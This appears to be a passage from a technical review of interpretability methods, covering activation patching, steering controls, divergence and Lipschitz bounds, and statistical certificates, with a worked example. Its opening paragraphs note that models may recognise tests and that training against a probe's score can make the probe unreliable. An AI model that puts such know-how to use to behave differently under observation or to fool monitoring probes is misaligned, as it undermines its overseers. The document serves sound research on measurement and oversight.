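Training a model directly on situations like those in an evaluation can also make the evaluation less reliable. In a post on its methods, Anthropic reports that such training can suppress misbehaviour in those situations, but that the improvement may not carry over to others. By contrast, adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests of AI agents, even though the tools were no use for the users' requests.

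### What a stored run can rule out

A model can't detect a researcher studying activations saved from a finished run, because nothing done to the saved file can affect that run. It also can't detect a probe that reads an exact copy of its activations while it is running, provided that nobody feeds the result back into the run. No detection threshold therefore applies to reading, but the model may still detect steering or patching, even when the researcher works from saved activations, because the altered model has to run again.

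A stored run still contains the effects of the prompt. If the prompt looked like a test, the model may have recognised it as one, and the file accurately records the result. Reading the file in finer detail can reveal that recognition but can't show what the model would have done without it. Runs from ordinary use avoid clues that a test is staged, but they seldom contain the high-stakes situations that developers build tests to study.

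Storing a run also does not ensure that a probe stays reliable once its results are used in training, because the file describes only the version of the model that produced it. Developers who penalise the probe's score, or keep adjusting the model until the score looks good, change the next version. They would need to test the probe again on that version, using evidence that played no part in the training.

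## Methods for bounding the distortion

Researchers can limit how far a measurement misleads by testing a probe on evidence that was not used to train it. They have several other methods, and each covers only some kinds of error. A method's "floor" here means the smallest upper limit on error that it can guarantee. If a test shows that an intervention changes unrelated answers by less than 10%, the true change could be zero, but the test alone can't rule out a change just under 10%.

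### Controls

The simplest control replaces an activation with itself, which should change nothing. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) ran four versions of this check on Qwen2.5-7B, including one that used a stored copy and one that added a vector of zeros. All 1,344 effects were exactly zero. A result like this rules out errors from the act of patching, but not from patching in the wrong place, because the output also stays the same if the software reads from the wrong token and writes back to that token.

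Repeating the clean run with different batch sizes and attention routines bounds the rounding noise. The largest difference between clean runs is the smallest effect worth trusting, at least for the setups the researcher tried. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a set of tests for whether internal measurements are good enough to act on, applies a related check to Qwen2.5-7B. The model had to complete a repeated pattern, and Erramilli kept only prompts on which it clearly preferred the right answer to two wrong ones. For the prompts used to find the relevant attention heads, this preference had to hold under two attention routines. About 85% of the 3,072 prompts passed. But the right answer was the model's actual next token on only 24% of the unselected prompts, so the findings about those heads apply to a narrower task than free writing.

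Researchers also need to vary the size of the change, because noise or a plateau in the model's response can hide the effect of a small change, and a large change can break the model. A setting that looks safe in the sweep that selected it still needs testing on new data. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried steering strengths from −2 to 2 on four models and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each behaviour and direction of steering, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the performance loss on three benchmarks within a set limit, then retested it on new questions. Only 9 of the 24 chosen settings passed the retest with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points and 43 of 56 at 5 points. Some of the failures at 1 point may come from statistical uncertainty, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay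 within the limit.

Researchers also change the internal state along random directions, by the same amount, to check that the direction of a change matters as well as its size. Raj's steering vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while random directions moved it by about 0.1. One random direction isn't enough for this check, because individual directions can have a much larger effect than the average. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered a score for social events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

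Two patches that cover several tokens can have the same total length but different lengths at individual tokens. A patch with length 3 at one token and 4 at another has a total (Euclidean) length of 5, as does a patch with length 5 at one token and 0 at the other. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore matches patch lengths both in total and token by token. It measures the lengths after rounding and accepts a match only if they agree to within 0.1%.

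### Harder controls than random directions

A random direction is a weak control for a steering vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost always nearly perpendicular to the direction being tested, and it may barely affect the model's output. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore scales each control until it changes the output on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does. It also uses controls that look more like real steering vectors. A steering vector is often the average difference between paired examples, such as a flattering answer and an honest one. Reversing some of the pairs at random produces a control that uses the same examples and method but scrambles which answer is which.

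A vector that reduces flattery by Qwen3-14B moved the logit gap between the two answers by 4.23. The table compares this vector with 320 controls of each kind. A cosine of 1 means a control points in the same direction as the real vector, and a cosine of 0 means the two are at right angles.

| Control | Typical cosine (either sign) | Controls with cosine above 0.5 (%) | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below |
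|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.014 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Random, within the activations' main directions | 0.34 | 7.8 | 3.84 |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 0.58 | 25.3 | 4.12 |

The real vector outperformed every control of the first two kinds. Four of the reversed-pair controls outperformed it, but they were nearly copies of the real vector, with cosines above 0.8, so their results are weak evidence against it. A control can therefore be too different from the real intervention or too similar to it, and Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend reporting the cosines so that readers can judge.

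Another option is to use a vector for a different concept or task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescaled several vectors to the same length and compared their effects. In a Qwen model, the steering vector for the right task scored 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction and 0.665 for another task's vector, so comparing only with the random direction would have been misleading. In a Llama model, the other task's vector had almost no effect, so this problem doesn't occur in every model.

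Shan's main experiment also shows why this kind of control matters. Shan subtracted Qwen's activations when asked for the next number from its activations when asked for the previous number, then added the difference to its activations on a prompt that asked for the next letter. For the letter "i", this should change the answer from "j" to "h". The patch produced 55% of the change that asking for the previous letter would have produced. Random directions produced about 3%, but the difference for the wrong operation produced 29%, so roughly half of the patch's effect was not specific to the operation under test.

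### From a small divergence to a limit on behaviour

Some interventions shouldn't affect a given text at all. Swapping "spider" for "ant", for instance, shouldn't change how a model continues a recipe for soup. To check, a researcher can compute the next-token probabilities without the intervention, $P$, and with it, $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are, in units called nats:

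$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Pinsker's inequality turns this number into a limit on behaviour. For any event $E$, such as the next token being a number,

$$|P(E) - Q(E)| \leq \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. If the unaltered model outputs a number 30% of the time, the altered model does so between 20% and 40% of the time. The limit holds for every event that depends on the next token, including events the researcher did not check.

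The limit weakens quickly for longer texts because the divergences add up. If each of 50 tokens contributes an average of 0.02 nats over texts written by the unaltered model, the total is 1 nat and the limit is $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. At 100 tokens the limit reaches 1, which rules out nothing. A different inequality, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-D}}$, stays below 1, but at 100 tokens it gives 0.93, which is hardly more useful. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1 over 50 tokens, the researcher would need an average divergence of 0.0004 nats per token.

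Pinsker's inequality also gives a loose bound for rare events. Under this bound, an event that normally happens 0.1% of the time could happen up to 10.1% of the time. Comparing only the probabilities that the event does and doesn't happen lowers that limit to about 2.4%. This would still be a 24-fold increase, which would matter a great deal if the event were a harmful answer.

An average divergence can hide large changes on a few prompts. Luo, Liang and Xuan set their controls to an average of about 0.1 nats over unrelated prompts. If a next-token divergence averages 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average change in probability to 0.22. But the same average could come from one prompt with a divergence of 1 nat and nine with none, and the limit for that one prompt is 0.71. Researchers should report the largest divergence as well as the average.

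All of these limits apply only to the output. An intervention can leave every next-token probability unchanged and still change how the network computes them, so a small divergence in the output doesn't support a claim about the mechanism.

### Why Lipschitz bounds are usually too loose

Another approach would guarantee in advance how much any change to an activation can affect the output. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$ if

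$$\lVert f(h + v) - f(h)\rVert \leq L\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for every $h$ and $v$. If $L$ were 3, a change of length 0.01 could move the output by at most 0.03, and no experiment would be needed to confirm it.

It is hard to find a small $L$ for a deep network. The usual method is to find a constant for each layer and multiply them, as *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) does in one of its proofs. Multiplying them assumes that every layer stretches the change as much as it can, which may be impossible. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

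The excess in the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even if a layer's contribution to the residual stream has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole layer is 2, because the stream carries the original change forward and the contribution could add an equal change in the same direction. For 32 such layers, the bound is $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion.

Attention is harder to bound because it multiplies activations by one another. Similarly, the slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which has no upper limit but stays below 20 as long as $x$ stays below 10. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant only when its inputs stay within a bounded region. Calculating the exact constant is also impractical. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that this is NP-hard, so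 there is probably no efficient general method.

Researchers can instead build a model with a small Lipschitz constant from the start. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters under such limits (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, 2025). A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The true constant is probably far smaller, but a bound that large can't rule out any effect of any intervention. A guarantee for the less accurate model also wouldn't apply to the ordinary one.

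Neither kind of bound is much use against dormant changes, which affect the output only in untested contexts. A researcher can calculate a divergence only for the prompts they run. A Lipschitz bound over all contexts covers the untested ones, but it is too large to exclude a change there. A smaller constant estimated from the slopes on the tested prompts might not hold elsewhere. In the three-class example from Grant and colleagues, no measurement in the contexts where the patch worked as intended would have ruled out a different result in other contexts.

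### Keeping altered activations close to natural ones

Instead of limiting the damage from an unnatural activation, researchers can try to avoid creating one. Grant and colleagues do this by changing how distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap. They work out what a successful swap should represent, collect natural activations that represent the same thing, and average them. The average, $h_{\text{CL}}$, serves as a target for the altered activation $\hat h$. The "counterfactual latent loss" penalises the distance between the two and rewards them for pointing the same way:

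$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

In the spider experiment, the target for a swap from "spider" to "ant" would be the average activation over prompts that call for "ant" but otherwise match the original prompt.

They first added this loss to the usual training objective for a 7-billion-parameter model. When they gave it a small weight, the altered activations moved closer to natural ones and the swaps remained as accurate as before. They then tested a version of the loss that applies only to the swapped directions, using artificial activations from ten classes. The distance between altered and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was 99.7% with the ordinary objective and 99.9% with the new one. The directions learned with the new objective also worked better on classes left out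 of training.

Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating it. The target can also be misleading, because an average of natural activations may not be natural. Their three-unit network classifies the average class-A activation as class B, so pulling every patched activation towards that average would make the patches fail for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

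Averaging fails in this way when natural activations lie along a curve. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on a circle of radius 1, but their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is only 0.71 from the centre. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found curves like this in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it learned to predict the next number with the right mean and spread. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve.

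They then tried to steer the model from an average of 300 to 500. Moving in a straight line, by adding half the difference between the activations for 300 and 700, shifted the predictions towards 500 but also made them much more spread out. Following a curve fitted through the intermediate activations shifted the average and kept the spread close to 100. A researcher who used only the straight line might have concluded that the model stores the average and the spread together. A second version of the method, which built its path from probes, worked well only between about 300 and 500. The experiments also relied on knowing which quantity varied along the curve, and few concepts in ordinary language have such a scale.

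A more general method learns what natural activations look like from examples. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on a billion activations. Image generators use the same technique, which learns to remove random noise. To correct an altered activation $h$, they first mix it with noise $\epsilon$:

$$h_t = (1 - t)\,h + t\,\epsilon$$

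With $t$ set to 0.5, the diffusion model removes the noise in 20 steps. The result should retain the researcher's broad change but replace unnatural details with plausible ones. In Llama models steered towards a concept, this correction gave more fluent text for the same amount of the concept.

The correction itself introduces some error. Applying it to unaltered activations raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The activations it generates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama also don't fully match real ones. On a measure that compares the averages and variation of two sets of activations, they were 5.93 from real ones, while two sets of real activations were 2.60 apart.

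The researcher also loses some control over the experiment, because the diffusion model determines part of the change. If the model removes "ant" as an unlikely detail, the patch will seem to have no effect. The model also processes one token at a time, so it can't detect a mismatch between tokens, such as "ant" at the last token and "webs" at an earlier one.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

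Any experiment uses a limited number of prompts, so its average could be off by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides intervals for this error. The researcher must first state which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and choose a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score can be the share of the original behaviour that the patch restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

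Here $g$ is a measure of behaviour, such as the gap between two logits, and the "corrupted" run uses an altered prompt. If the gap is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after the patch, the recovery is 0.75. The quantity to estimate is the average recovery over all declared inputs and interventions.

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Many researchers instead check the results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing. Doing this with ten evenly spaced checks raises the chance of error from 5% to about 19%. With a 95% anytime-valid interval, the researcher can stop at any point, because in at least 95% of experiments every interval from the first run to the last contains the true average.

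A researcher can build such an interval by betting. For each possible value $m$ of the true average, the researcher starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the scores will differ from $m$. After a score $Y$, a bet of size $\lambda$ multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore discard every value of $m$ for which the money reaches 20 dollars. For example, if $m = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and every score is 0.95, the money grows by 22.5% per run and passes 20 dollars on the fifteenth run.

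The study used this betting method on the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, restoring only the attention heads in a proposed mechanism. For a set of 13 heads, it certified an average recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 runs and at least 0.95 after 357. A simpler anytime-valid method needed 1,875 runs to certify 0.90. After 2,000 runs, the betting interval extended about 0.005 either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.070 for the simpler method.

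The guarantee covers the average over the declared inputs, so an average recovery of 0.95 is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in twenty. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other kinds of prompt or stronger interventions. The study compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with simplified versions of it, while swapping some of their internal values with those from other images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 runs certified agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, its agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions reached 90%.

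The choice of score can also hide problems. The method clips recovery to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots by 40% counts as perfect and one that makes the behaviour worse counts as 0. A high score also doesn't identify the mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, a set of only three heads also reached 0.90 after 110 runs, so the certificate gives little reason to prefer the account with 13 heads. According to the study, its method addresses how to estimate a quantity accurately, and researchers still have to show that it was the right quantity to estimate.

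Choosing the best of many results also invalidates an ordinary guarantee. Shan tested a family of 36 possible transfers between tasks on two separate data sets. Five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both. A researcher who had stopped after the first set would have reported four transfers that failed to replicate. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among the candidates, so that ten candidates each get 0.5% instead of 5%.

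### Tests for side effects

A patch can have the intended effect and also change something else, which the researcher can detect only by choosing other quantities to monitor. *Mechanistic Tomography* reports a test on a small transformer that Erramilli trained on tokens generated by two independent random processes, each with a hidden state. The model had to estimate both states to predict the next token, and Erramilli could calculate the best possible estimates exactly.

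Erramilli tried to steer the model's estimate for the first process without moving its estimate for the second, deliberately using a flawed instrument. Both the instrument's reading and the direction in which it pushed mixed in half of the second estimate. Squared error on the target fell from 25.02 to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 achieved by an instrument that read and pushed only the first estimate. But movement in the second estimate more than doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. The test can't show whether the flawed reading or the flawed push was responsible. It does show that success on the target is no evidence that nothing else moved.

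Even the target can be wrong when the instrument reports success. Suppose a probe reads 1 when the true value is 1.2, and a controller adjusts the activations until the probe reads 3. If the true value moves in step with the probe, it ends at 3.2. If it moves 10% more than the probe does, it ends at 3.4. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli derives a formula for the true error that is left after the adjustments. With $R$ for the error that the probe reports at the start and $s$ for the share of it that remains at the end, the formula is

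$$\text{true error} = sR - b - \rho R\,(1 - s)$$

Here $b$ is how far the probe's first reading falls below the true value, and $\rho$ is the fraction by which the true value moves more than the probe does. In the example, $R$ is 2, $b$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.1 and $s$ is close to 0, so the true error is $-0.4$. The formula is exact only for linear systems, but in small trained transformers it predicted the direction of the error in 96% of cases. To use it, the researcher must know the true value in at least some runs.

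Averages can also hide side effects. Suppose the aim is to lower a logit gap by 1. Ablating one set of heads lowers it by 1 on every prompt, and ablating another lowers it by 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest. Both have the right average, but the second misses by 1 every time. In GPT-2 Small, Erramilli found that sets of heads chosen by their predicted average effect missed the aim by 1.093 on average, worse than the 1.000 from leaving the model alone. Sets chosen for a small predicted miss did better, missing by 0.891. When the aim was to lower the gap by only 0.5, even those sets did 46% worse than doing nothing. Including "no intervention" among the options is therefore a useful test.

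Side effects can also go undetected by the benchmarks used to choose the settings. Raj chose settings that kept losses on three benchmarks within 3 points, then tested the models on two other benchmarks. The models became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rising by 6.6%. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The size of that loss is uncertain because the maths test had only 64 questions and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings.

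### One patch from start to finish

The following example applies these methods to one experiment, using illustrative numbers. A researcher believes that one direction in the residual stream, halfway through a model and at the last token, carries the identity of an animal. To test this, the researcher runs the spider prompt and replaces the component along that direction with its value from the prompt about the animal that builds anthills. The score is the logit for "8" minus the logit for "6", which averages 4.0 on spider prompts and −4.0 on anthill prompts.

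Before patching anything, the researcher writes down which prompts the claim covers. They are English questions about numbers of legs, written from twenty templates, that the unaltered model answers correctly. Ten templates are for developing the experiment and ten are for the final test. Patching each activation with itself does not change the score. Running the clean prompts in batches of 1, 8 and 32 changes it by up to 0.05, so the researcher will ignore any smaller effect.

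The researcher then varies how far the component moves towards its replacement value:

| Share of the full replacement | Average score | Combined probability of "6" and "8" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | −0.8 | 0.92 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 0.91 |
| 1.5 | −2.3 | 0.55 |

The score barely moves at first, which suggests a plateau, so testing only a small change would badly underestimate the effect. At 1.5, the model starts to give answers that are neither 6 nor 8. The researcher therefore uses the full replacement, which produces 6.0 of the possible 8.0, a recovery of 0.75.

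Two hundred random directions of the same length each move the score by at most 0.7. This doesn't show whether the patched direction represents the animal or just the number 6, so the researcher applies the same patch to prompts that ask which class of animals the web-spinner belongs to. The answer moves 60% of the way from "arachnids" to "insects", which a direction for the number 6 would be unlikely to cause.

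Next, the researcher compares activity in the later layers with thousands of ordinary runs and finds five neurons that are more active after the patch than in any of those runs. Limiting these neurons to their natural range reduces the effect from 6.0 to 4.8. The 1.2 difference may have come through a hidden pathway, so the researcher adopts the lower figure, a recovery of 0.60. Choosing this figure is a judgement, because limiting the neurons is another intervention and could have its own side effects.

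To look for side effects, the researcher makes the same replacement in 1,000 passages of unrelated text. The next-token divergence averages 0.02 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event changes by at most 0.1 on average. In the worst passage the divergence is 0.5 nats, which raises the limit to 0.5. The researcher reports this passage, which is about beekeeping, along with the average.

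The final test uses 400 new pairs of prompts from the ten reserved templates, with everything else fixed, including the limits on the five neurons. The average recovery is again 0.60. For a number of runs chosen in advance, a simple 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 400}} \approx 0.07$$

either side, so the average recovery is at least 0.53. If the researcher had been watching the results and could have stopped at any time, the simple anytime-valid interval would extend 0.14 either side, and the guarantee would fall to 0.46.

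The researcher can now report that, on English questions of this kind, replacing the direction produces on average at least 53% of the change that a different animal would produce, without relying on the five unusual neurons. To extend the claim to Spanish questions, the researcher would have to declare a new set of prompts and repeat the tests.
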